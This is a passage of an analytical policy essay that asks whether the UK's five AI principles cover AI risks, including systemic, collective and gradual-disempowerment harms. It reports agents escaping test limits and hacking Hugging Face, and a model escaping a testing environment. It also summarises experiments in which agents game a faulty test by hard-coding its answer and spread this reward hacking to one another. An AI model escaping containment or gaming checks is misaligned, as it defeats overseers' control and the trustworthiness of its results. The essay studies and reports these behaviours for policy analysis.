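Salvaggio is right to be cautious about the figures, because nobody outside the company can check the most important evidence, and a company preparing to sell shares has reason to make its technology sound powerful. The Institute is harder to suspect of marketing, since it has no shares to sell. But even the Institute is uncertain how far automation will go, and its primer says progress could slow down or speed up.

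People can lose control of an AI system that has no part in building its successor, so doubts about self-improvement do not rule out loss of control. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised one such incident in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets. Khanna (2026), a member of the US Congress, reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had escaped a testing environment in August.

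Both incidents show models acting outside limits that people had set for them, but neither shows that a model could permanently escape human control. They may be ordinary security failures caused by weak barriers, and better barriers may prevent a repeat. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in late 2025, the Institute had found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy only in controlled experiments, and no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in its tests.

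Limited failures of control have therefore happened, while the likelihood of a catastrophic one remains disputed. The risk still belongs in an assessment of the five principles, because ministers wanted their central risk register to include unlikely but very serious risks.

### Models used only inside the company

The British approach regulates uses of AI, so it works best when a company puts a model into a product that a sector regulator can examine. But a developer may use its most capable model for some time before anyone else can. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, estimated that top AI companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026.

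The UK government's 2024 definitions of developer, deployer and end user fit poorly when a company uses its own agents to write code for its next model. The company is not providing a product or service to anyone else, so it is arguably not a deployer, and there is no end user. It is still a developer, but the government found legal responsibilities least clear for developers of the most capable models.

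Keeping a model in-house prevents outsiders from misusing it through a public service, but somebody could still steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could act outside its limits. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents under test, so a rule that applied only once somebody offered a product to the public would not yet have covered them. Onwurah asked the minister what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether developers' voluntary commitments were still enough.

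Better reporting would help. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes that a developer write a risk report whenever it begins to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In the report, the developer would argue why this use was safe, and it could give regulators sensitive details about insider threats in confidence. This would apply the accountability principle before release, although regulators would still need enough expertise to judge the argument. For now, Britain relies on requests. Burnham has asked developers to be open about the risks, and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI with the other G20 countries in 2027.

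### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can copy the trained parameters, and the developer cannot get them back. Most of the safeguards on Astra depend on OpenAI running the model on computers it controls, where OpenAI can restrict a suspicious account, watch for misuse or withdraw a feature. None of these measures works once a criminal has a copy of a model on a private machine. The AI Security Institute adds that refusals are also much less dependable in open-weight models, because users can train the model to stop refusing.

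A regulator could still punish the developer or order websites to remove the files. Paul Weiss notes that action after the event may fail for open-source models in particular. Such action is harder once many copies are in circulation. An open-weight model can also become more dangerous with its parameters unchanged, if people find better ways to use it. A test that found little risk at release might be out of date a year later.

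Open release lets a small company adapt a model without paying a large one for access, a hospital run it without sending patients' records elsewhere, and independent researchers study how it works. Most open-weight models are not dangerous enough to justify giving up these benefits. If one were, the safety principle would be effective only if applied before publication, but the broad reading does not specify how much risk should stop a developer from publishing.

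### Developers in other countries

Britain also depends on decisions that other countries make. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, observes that a few companies in the United States and China do most advanced AI development, and that it is unclear on what terms Britain will have access to the results. A British regulator can tell a British bank how to use an American model, but it has much less influence over how the American company trains it, and the company makes the most important choices before the bank buys access.

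The American government can restrict access to AI models directly. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An order like this can keep a dangerous capability from foreign criminals, but it can also keep it from a British hospital that wants to find its own security weaknesses. British regulators have no say in such an order, however well they apply the five principles.

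British testing can still produce useful evidence about foreign models. In July the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development", according to a passage that Khanna quotes. British companies could use that finding to decide not to rely on the model's safeguards. But the Institute is a research organisation, so it could not order Moonshot AI to improve them.

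## Systemic risks from systems that each comply

When British and American researchers evaluated Kimi K3, they examined a single model. The five principles similarly focus on individual systems, describing how an AI system should behave and what the organisations behind it should do. But some risks arise only when many systems are used together, and checking each one separately may not reveal them.

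### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for the risks that come from widespread use of general-purpose AI across the economy and society. The EU's AI Act defines the term more narrowly. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, explain that under the Act a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on those models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). One model can therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act without interacting with any other. The EU's code of practice specifies four such risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

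Hacker and colleagues object that the European definition of systemic risk differs from the term's original use in finance. One of the most cited financial definitions refers to breakdowns in "an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". By that standard, a model trained with little computing power could pose a systemic risk if enough banks relied on it. The European definition is still practical, because a regulator has to know which companies its rules apply to, and computing power is easier to measure than a society's dependence on a model.

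The wider meaning fits the British debate better. The people who asked the UK government to add systemic risks to its principles also wanted it to include wider societal impacts, and were not thinking only of the most advanced models.

Systemic risk in this wider sense challenges the claim that the principles cover the risks of AI. A group of systems can be dangerous even if none of them is dangerous alone, just as a crowd can crush somebody while everyone in it walks carefully. If the principles apply to each system separately, every system can comply and the danger can remain. One clear case of harm caused by systems that all complied would be enough to refute the claim.

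### Ten employers and one model

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified applicant is 0.1 to the power of ten, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, and it scores an application the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases.

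The table shows what to expect if 1,000 qualified people each apply to all ten employers.

| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with no wrongful rejection | 349 | 900 |
| People whom some of the ten wrongly reject | 651 | 0 |
| People whom all ten wrongly reject | 0 | 100 |

The shared model makes no more mistakes than ten separate recruiters would, and most applicants do better with it. But its mistakes all fall on the same 100 people. An applicant can usually find a job elsewhere after one wrongful rejection, but may have to leave the profession after ten.

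Each employer could comply with the principles and still contribute to this result. It could tell applicants about the tool, measure its accuracy, keep good records and check that errors do not fall more heavily on women or ethnic minorities. The 100 people might have nothing in common except an unusual career history, which equality law does not protect.

Excluding the same 100 people from ten jobs might fall under the fairness principle, which says that AI systems should not "create unfair market outcomes". But it is hard to say who would be in breach, because no employer caused the outcome alone, and each would have made just as many mistakes with a different tool of the same accuracy.

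The principle of contestability and redress is more useful. If recruiters read rejected applications afresh, ten of them are unlikely to all make the same mistake. If each review had an independent 50 per cent chance of correcting the error, the chance of ten final rejections would fall from one in ten to about one in 10,000. But the applicant would have to challenge all ten decisions, and people seldom challenge a rejection that looks ordinary.

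An employer could also help by switching to an equally accurate model with independent errors. If one of the ten did so, the chance of rejection by all ten would fall to one in 100. That employer would gain nothing, because its own error rate would stay at 10 per cent. It also probably does not know what the other nine are using, and the principles give no reason why it, rather than one of the others, should switch.

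Both columns of the table show extreme cases. Human recruiters share prejudices, so their errors were never independent, and employers who buy the same model may give it different instructions. Research is needed to measure how much difference sharing a model makes in practice.

### Research on shared models

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop variety, which can all succumb to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this reliance can do harm even if the algorithm doesn't fail.

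In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same set of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own human evaluator, who is less accurate. The firm that chooses first hires its top-ranked candidate. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm must hire the algorithm's runner-up. If the second firm uses its own evaluator instead, it can often hire that evaluator's favourite, who may be better than the runner-up even though the evaluator makes more mistakes.

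Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under some conditions, each firm does better using the hiring algorithm, whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. Their proof is about a simplified market and doesn't show how often these conditions hold. But it does mean that a regulator could correctly advise each firm to adopt the more accurate tool and leave all of them worse off.

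In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used real data to test the effect of sharing. They used the term "outcome homogenization" for how far the rate at which every system fails the same person exceeds the rate expected if the systems' errors were independent. In the example of the ten employers, the first rate is a billion times the second.

The researchers found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial or other groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss much of it. Results for systems built on the same foundation model were mixed and depended a good deal on how developers had adapted the model to each task. If ten employers use one foundation model through ten different products, their results might therefore be closer to either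 column of the table.

These findings make the danger credible but do not show how large it is in Britain, because neither study measured how many employers, banks or hospitals share a model. Hacker and colleagues are also concerned about sharing across sectors. If a leading language model is biased, it can affect recruitment, lending and online content moderation at once, and a person who is refused a job may be refused a loan because of the same bias.

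### Agents that affect one another

Copies of a recruitment model make the same mistakes without communicating, but AI agents can also influence one another by trading, negotiating and building on each other's work. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from a Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) classify the resulting risks. They concentrate on emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts and cannot be deduced from the parts alone. They note that good behaviour by each part does not always produce a good overall effect, so the whole system needs its own assessment.

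One of their scenarios is an electricity grid in which AI agents buy and sell power. The agents might herd, all trading in the same direction at once and making prices swing. They might also collude tacitly, keeping prices high without any agreement to do so. Herding could happen on an ordinary street if every household had an agent that charged the car when electricity was cheapest. Each agent would do exactly what its owner wants, but together they might create a surge at two in the morning that the local grid could not handle.

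Darius and colleagues constructed their scenarios from existing research, so the study identifies possible failures but does not estimate how often they will occur. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used an experiment to test whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests for checking their code contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents were told not to try to get around the tests, and to stop and explain why if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the wrong answer. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

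When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 per cent also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file still cheated.

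Some teams were told, in one sentence of their instructions, that the check would accept any code that passed the visible tests. A third of the agents in these teams cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty and they had no example to copy. That sentence seems to have caused the cheating. Of 68 agents who read it while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and had not read it.

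Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent planted in each network always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, while agents without one did so 2 per cent of the time. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12 per cent.

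The effect varied widely. On another problem, no agent in the networks cheated, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid ran most of the experiments on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, usually planted the first cheat, and used only programming problems with one faulty test. The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread among agents, but they don't show how often it does in ordinary commercial use.

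These experiments also support a slightly different criticism of the principles from the one about the ten employers. Because Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule, the experiments bear on whether effective implementation would prevent breaches, rather than on harm without a breach. A developer who tested the agent alone could have honestly reported that it followed the rule 93 per cent of the time, but that figure would have been a very poor guide to its behaviour in a team.

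If a single company runs the whole team, the safety principle arguably covers it, because the team is itself an AI system and the company should have tested it as one. This argument does not work when agents from 50 companies interact in an electricity market, because no single company deploys the combined system or can test it.

### The Bank of England's warning about borrowing

According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England warned in November 2026 that the scale and breadth of AI financing made the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks, although it accepted that the investment was supporting economic growth. This risk does not come from the behaviour of any AI system. The Bank estimated that the largest cloud-computing companies would more than double their AI-related bond issues that year, to over $305 billion,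 or about 8 per cent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

The Bank of England described this danger in its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*. It expected borrowing and other outside finance to pay for about half of the planned investment. AI companies had also become more closely linked to credit markets and to one another, so a sharp fall in the price of their assets could cause losses for lenders as well as shareholders.

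Perfect compliance with the five principles would not remove this risk. Even if every model were safe, fair and well documented, the data centres might still earn too little to repay the loans. Better AI could even cause the shortfall, since some data centres might stand half empty if a new model gave the same answers with a tenth of the computing power.

A defender of the principles can fairly reply that this is a financial risk, not one that AI technologies pose. British investors lost heavily on railway shares in the 1840s, and rules about brakes or signals would not have prevented those losses. The reply is convincing for the bonds, especially as the Bank is already responsible for monitoring dangerous borrowing, so the case should count little against the principles.

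The distinction is harder to draw when banks use AI to trade. Hacker and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data may lead institutions to buy and sell together, which can worsen a market panic. Here the danger does come from the behaviour of AI systems, although each bank's model might pass every test a regulator set for it.

### What became of the risk register

The UK government recognised in 2024 that individual regulators could not deal with AI successfully "by acting in isolation", so it relied on its central team to judge whether the measures against AI risks were working. The team's register would be a "single source of truth" for regulators, departments and outside groups. Ministers told respondents that this oversight would "capture systemic risks and wider societal impacts".

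The register exists, but it does not appear to have been published. In a written answer in February 2024, a minister told Parliament that an initial version listed individual risks with their likelihood and impact, and that the government had committed to publishing it (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In a follow-up answer, also on Parallel Parliament, a minister said publication would begin in spring 2024.

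The Labour government kept the register after the election that July, but by December it was promising less. Lord Vallance, a minister, said only that the government was considering how best to engage the public on "our understanding of AI risks", according to Parallel Parliament. In February 2026 another minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the register covered "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK", including loss of control (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government then abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had maintained the register, and divided its responsibilities between other departments (Privacy Laws & Business, *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*). It is not clear which department now has the register.

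There may be good reasons to keep parts of the register secret, since it covers national security and a frank entry about a weakness could help an attacker. But outside groups cannot learn from a secret register, and nobody outside government can check whether it has an entry for the kind of shared failure that the ten employers illustrate.

The central team may not have the information to write such an entry, because employers have no general duty to tell it which models they have bought. Even government departments share their records of AI risks voluntarily, since the Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* only "encourages" them to. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts the absence of mandatory incident reporting among its ten gaps. A list of individual risks is also an awkward way to record how they are connected, although ministers said the team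 would look at factors that cut across many of them, such as the capabilities of models (Parallel Parliament).

Even if the team has everything it needs and adds the shared recruitment model to the register, no particular action has to follow. In February 2024 an MP asked whether the department had set a deadline for acting once a risk was on the register. The minister, Saqib Bhatti, did not give one. He replied that the right plan depended on the risk, and that in many cases another department was responsible for dealing with it (Parallel Parliament).

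A single deadline for every risk would be silly, because a flaw in a widely used model may need attention within days and a gradual change in the labour market may not. But the register meets only one of the four tests of coverage, because it can name a risk without obliging anyone to reduce it.

Monitoring is still useful, because someone has to notice a shared weakness before anyone can correct it, and neither a single employer nor a single-sector regulator is well placed to notice it. A minister who learns of a risk can ask a regulator to investigate or ask Parliament to change the law, but that protection would depend on a later political decision rather than on the principles. In September 2026, nearly three years after the central team began work, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body co-ordinated the regulation of AI, and that people would suffer harm without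 redress as a result.

### How financial regulators supervise a whole system

Regulators learned from the 2008 financial crisis that they could not keep a banking system safe by checking each bank separately. Suppose ten banks own the same bonds and the price falls. Each bank sells some of its bonds to reduce its risk, and a supervisor who looked at that bank alone would approve the sale as prudent. But together the ten sales push the price down further and leave every bank weaker.

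The Bank of England now has a Financial Policy Committee to deal with problems of this kind. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the committee's work as "identifying, monitoring and taking action to remove or reduce systemic risks". The committee decides how much extra capital banks must hold in good times to absorb losses in bad ones. It can direct the two main financial regulators to use certain other powers, such as limits on risky mortgage lending, and they must follow its other recommendations or explain why they will not. The central AI risk team identifies and monitors risks, but it has no comparable means of acting on them. The Bank also publishes the committee's view of the dangers and what it is doing about them, whereas the AI register is still unpublished.

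The Bank can also test how firms affect one another. In an exercise that ended in 2024, it asked about 50 financial firms how each would respond to the same market shock, then worked out what would happen if they all responded that way at once. A government team could do something similar for AI by finding out which models the largest employers, banks and hospitals depend on, and what would happen if one of those models failed or became unavailable. The American order of June 2026, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, suggests that losing access to a model is quite possible.

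With powers like the Financial Policy Committee's, such a team could also require important services to have a second supplier. If the second supplier's model were worse, this would increase the total number of errors. Suppose that five of the ten employers had to switch to a model that wrongly rejects 15 per cent of qualified applicants, and that its errors were independent of the first model's. Among the 1,000 applicants, the number rejected by all ten employers would fall from 100 to 15, but the total number of wrongful rejections would rise from 1,000 to 1,250. If both suppliers had built on the same foundation model, the total might rise by as much while the number rejected by all ten employers fell by much less.

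The comparison with finance has limits. Banks report their assets and debts in pounds, so a regulator can add them up, but nobody has a comparable unit for dependence on an AI model. Hacker and colleagues also point out that financial markets operate within fairly well-defined rules about capital, while the connections between AI systems are harder to see. Even the Financial Policy Committee cannot stop American technology companies from issuing bonds to pay for data centres, though it can make sure that British banks have enough capital to survive if the borrowers do not repay.

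## Collective and societal harms without a single victim

The AI principle of contestability and redress works only if somebody challenges an outcome, and for some of the harms AI might do, nobody is in a position to do that. By contrast, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can protect the stability of the banking system, which benefits everybody, without waiting for a customer to complain.

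### Three kinds of harm

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts the harms of AI by whose interests are set back. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person, such as a black man whom the police stop because a biased facial recognition system mistook him for a suspect. Collective harm is the sum of similar harms to members of a group, such as all the people with dark skin whom the system misidentifies. Societal harm affects an interest that everyone shares, beyond any losses to individuals. If a company uses AI to manipulate enough voters to change the result of an election, even people who never saw its messages get a government that would otherwise have lost.

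The three kinds of harm often occur together. Biased facial recognition, for example, also damages the shared interest in living in a society that treats people equally, even for those whose faces the system recognises perfectly. But a remedy for one kind may do little about another, and Smuha gives three reasons why individual claims protect society poorly. First, people may not know about a harm or be able to prove its cause (the knowledge gap problem). Second, the harm to each person may be too small to pursue (the threshold problem). If a pricing tool overcharges ten million shoppers by 50p each, they lose £5 million between them, but none is likely to sue over 50p. Third, people may accept a practice that harms others because they benefit from it themselves (the egocentrism problem). Someone who lets a free app use their personal data may be helping its owner to target people who never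 consented.

### What a complaint needs

A complaint needs a decision to challenge, a person it harmed, and an organisation accountable for it. The case of Ms Smith, the job applicant whom a biased tool rejected, had all three, though she might have struggled to prove it or pay for it.

AI can harm a town without anyone making a decision about the town that residents could contest. If an AI assistant summarises local news so well that readers stop visiting the local newspaper's website, the paper may close and nobody will report on the council any more.

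In other cases there is a decision, but nobody has a reason to complain about it. Suppose a council's software misreads a benefits rule and pays some claimants too much. The claimants benefit, and each taxpayer loses a fraction of a penny. But the council is no longer applying the law as Parliament wrote it. Smuha is similarly concerned that when officials rely on systems they cannot assess, nobody is properly accountable for whether the decisions are legal.

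Or the harm may have no single author, as with the ten employers whose shared model shuts the same people out of every job.

### One vote in 200

Suppose 20 million voters in the United Kingdom use the same AI assistant, and its answers about party policies slightly favour one party, though nobody at the developer intended this. If the assistant moves one user in 200 to that party, 100,000 votes change. Spread evenly over the country's 650 constituencies, that is about 154 votes in each. If all of those votes move from one leading candidate to the other, the gap between them shifts by about 308 votes, which is enough to decide a very close seat.

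No voter can show that theirs was one of the 100,000 votes the assistant changed. A civil court normally requires a claimant to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true, and the chance that the assistant changed any one user's vote is 0.5 per cent. If all 20 million users sued, every claim would therefore fail, although 100,000 of them would be justified. The affected voters may be the least likely to suspect anything, since they probably believe they made up their own minds.

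A shift of half a percentage point is detectable only in very large samples. An opinion poll of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two percentage points, more than four times the size of this effect. A randomised experiment would need roughly 157,000 people with the assistant and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift. The developer could perhaps run such an experiment, but it has no duty to, and hardly anyone else could.

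Testing the assistant's answers for political slant would be much easier than measuring its effect on votes, and a regulator could cite the safety or accountability principle when asking for such a test. But it is not clear which regulator would ask, because this kind of misinformation is legal and Ofcom has no powers over it.

Changing people's votes can be acceptable. Newspapers openly favour parties, and an assistant that changed votes by correcting a false belief about tax policy would help voters. The assistant in the example does harm because its slant is hidden and unjustified. To tell the two assistants apart, a regulator would need a standard of political impartiality, which the five principles do not contain.

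### *Lloyd v Google*

A British case unrelated to AI illustrates how hard it is to bring a claim on behalf of millions of people. Richard Lloyd alleged that Google secretly tracked the internet activity of some 4 million iPhone users in England and Wales for several months in 2011 and 2012. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021), he also alleged that Google used their data commercially without their knowledge or consent.

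Lloyd brought a representative action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone with the same interest, without asking them to sign up. CMS's *Google defeats Lloyd's claim* puts the damages sought at about £3 billion, or £750 per user. Google is an American company, so Lloyd needed the court's permission to serve the claim abroad. According to the judgment, *Lloyd v Google LLC*, the High Court refused permission and the Court of Appeal reversed that decision.

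In November 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for Google. It held that the Data Protection Act 1998 did not allow damages for losing control of one's data without proof of financial damage or distress (Monckton Chambers, *Representative actions & data protection*, 2021). A court would therefore have to assess compensation person by person. A heavy user upset by the tracking might be entitled to something, while a light user who did not mind might get nothing. The claim could not go ahead as a representative action on that basis.

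Panopticon's *Representation of the people* (2021) points out that the ruling still allows a representative action to establish that a company broke the law, after which people could seek damages individually or through a group action. But Harbord and Owen, in *Lloyd v Google [2021] UKSC 50*, warn that practical difficulties could make this two-stage approach unviable. Money is probably one difficulty, since the first stage is expensive and produces no compensation, and few people would then go to the trouble of proving distress for a few hundred pounds.

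Parliament could make such claims easier. In competition law, it already allows claims on behalf of everyone affected, in which a tribunal can award a total sum without assessing each person's loss. But even this would not help the voters, because nobody knows which 100,000 of the 20 million people had their votes changed by the assistant. In the Google case, all 4 million iPhone users had allegedly been tracked. Compensation would also not help everyone else who has to live under a government that should have lost.

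### Jobs that nobody advertises

The voting assistant had a fault, but AI can also do harm when it works as intended. The UK government's 2024 list of societal harms included job losses, which are more likely if the technology works well.

The best evidence on jobs so far comes from the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. This gap had widened steadily since August 2025, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employment fell mainly in occupations where AI tends to replace human tasks, and was flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers.

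The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or control for interest rates and remote work. It shrinks when they control for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They present their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI has caused.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a related effect in a national household survey and did not find it. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but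 that broader rate did not increase significantly either.

The two findings are compatible. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café is counted neither as a programmer in the payroll data nor as unemployed in Fairlie and Wu's figures. A household survey also includes fairly few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest effect.

*There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports later evidence. One analyst calculated that the productivity trend in the three American sectors that use AI most had risen from 2.2 to 5 per cent since 2022. A report attributed to Goldman Sachs linked exposure to AI with unemployment in fields such as finance and administration. But the productivity figures may partly reflect firms employing fewer people rather than producing more, and none of this evidence is about Britain. AI is probably making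 it harder for young Americans to start out in some occupations, but there is little sign yet of a wider effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. An employee who loses a job can ask why, and can sometimes challenge the dismissal. But if an accountancy firm stops taking on trainees because software prepares the accounts, the firm advertises no vacancy and rejects no applicants. The software might satisfy all five principles. Even a legal right to contest every automated decision would not help a graduate who was never considered for a job.

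### Power in fewer hands

When software replaces trainees, the money that would have paid them goes to the firm's owners, its customers or the company that sells the software. If AI took over a large share of work, a few companies and their shareholders could become extremely rich and could spend some of that money on lobbying.

Competition law deals with part of this by forbidding companies to abuse a dominant position and letting the authorities block harmful mergers. But a company can lawfully become dominant by making the best product, and competition law sets no limit on how much political influence it may then have. *Collective Societal Risks*, by Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, describes a similar gap in EU law, where rules that concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals overlook the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

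### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that such changes could end with humanity permanently losing its influence over society, without any AI system seizing power and without a sudden leap in AI's abilities. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
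2. They serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to the others, for example when rich companies lobby governments.
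6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

For over a century, about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, so workers have money to spend and firms make what they want to buy. Governments also depend on people. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has reason to educate and listen to them, while states funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order to shoot. AI could end this dependence if taxes on AI companies replaced taxes on wages and machines did the policing.

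People could lose influence without anyone intending it. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to competitors that do not, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its developer wants is not enough, because the loss could occur even if every system followed its instructions.

People might also lose control while keeping their formal powers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how a series of reasonable decisions to delegate could weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change objectives. Ministers would still sign documents, but they might have no practical way to choose anything other than what AI systems recommended. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests how this could begin in ordinary workplaces, where teams that rely on AI might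 outcompete others because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well.

### Objections to the argument

One set of objections appears in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post of rough notes on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum. It accepts that people may stop earning wages but questions why AI systems would own anything. If people own the companies, the income from AI goes to people, and governments could heavily tax anything AI systems earned. The leaders of the main governments and AI companies could also ask AI advisers whether they were losing control, and they are few enough to agree on a response.

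On this view, AI that does what people want would probably lead to an extreme concentration of power, but not to everybody losing it. The post guesses that everybody losing power even with such AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. It adds that a gradual change leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if it decided better than they do.

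Kulveit and colleagues partly answer the point about tax. If most people lived on payments from the state, the government would no longer depend on them, so the tax would solve the economic problem but create a political one. This does not explain how the people running the government would also lose their power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario treats society as passive, with feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. Workers who lose out may organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. The United States, China and the EU also have such different institutions that a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely. These are good reasons to doubt the scenario as a forecast, but they are less reassuring about the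 outcome, since Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

The weakest step in the argument is from most people losing influence to everybody losing it. But the five principles could fail even if that step is wrong. Power could pass from most citizens to a few owners and officials, which would be a very serious societal harm, even if every AI system involved were safe, transparent and fair to each individual it dealt with. This is still a projection, so it is weaker evidence against the principles than a harm that has already happened.

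### Whether AI regulation should deal with these harms

It may be unreasonable to expect five principles for AI to prevent unemployment or preserve democracy. The fairness principle already covers "unfair market outcomes", so a regulator could cite it against pricing software that helped landlords to overcharge their tenants. Competition law protects consumers in general, and election law protects voters in general by limiting campaign spending. The authorities can enforce both without identifying anyone who has suffered a loss. Shipping containers put many dockers out of work, and better safety rules for cranes would not have saved their jobs. If AI similarly reduces the demand for junior accountants, the useful responses are training, benefits and perhaps changes to tax.

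Smuha accepts part of this, noting that many societal risks are not specific to AI and that broader remedies may work better. The point is largely right about jobs but weaker for the voting assistant, because spending limits apply to people who campaign, and the developer was not campaigning. But if tax, labour or constitutional policy has to deal with a risk, the principles do not cover it, and the claim in question 5 is true only of a shorter list of risks. The UK government could have defended a shorter list, but it counted job losses and growing market power among the harms of AI itself.

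### Remedies modelled on environmental law

Lawmakers faced a similar difficulty with pollution long before AI. A factory's smoke may do little provable damage to any one person but a good deal to a whole region over 20 years. Smuha therefore looks to EU environmental law for remedies that do not require an individual victim. Anyone planning a project likely to have significant environmental effects must assess them in advance, and the public can comment. A European agency publishes independent information about the state of the environment. Under the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, members of the public can obtain environmental information from public authorities, take part in decisions and go to court over breaches without proving personal harm.

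Smuha proposes similar arrangements for AI. A council that wanted software to decide benefits claims would first publish an assessment of its likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and anybody could respond. Citizens and campaign groups could ask for information about the system, and could go to court if the council skipped the assessment. In the case of the software that overpaid claimants, a taxpayers' group could bring a challenge without finding somebody who had lost money.

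These duties would help with the voting assistant only if they also applied to private companies. Smuha focuses mainly on public authorities, but suggests exploring similar rights for private services that have become part of public life, such as social media, with protection for business secrets. A developer might then have to test its assistant for political slant before an election and publish the results. If it did not, an election-monitoring group could sue the developer and would have to prove only that the test was missing, not that any vote had changed. Neither the contestability principle nor a claim like Lloyd's offers anything comparable.

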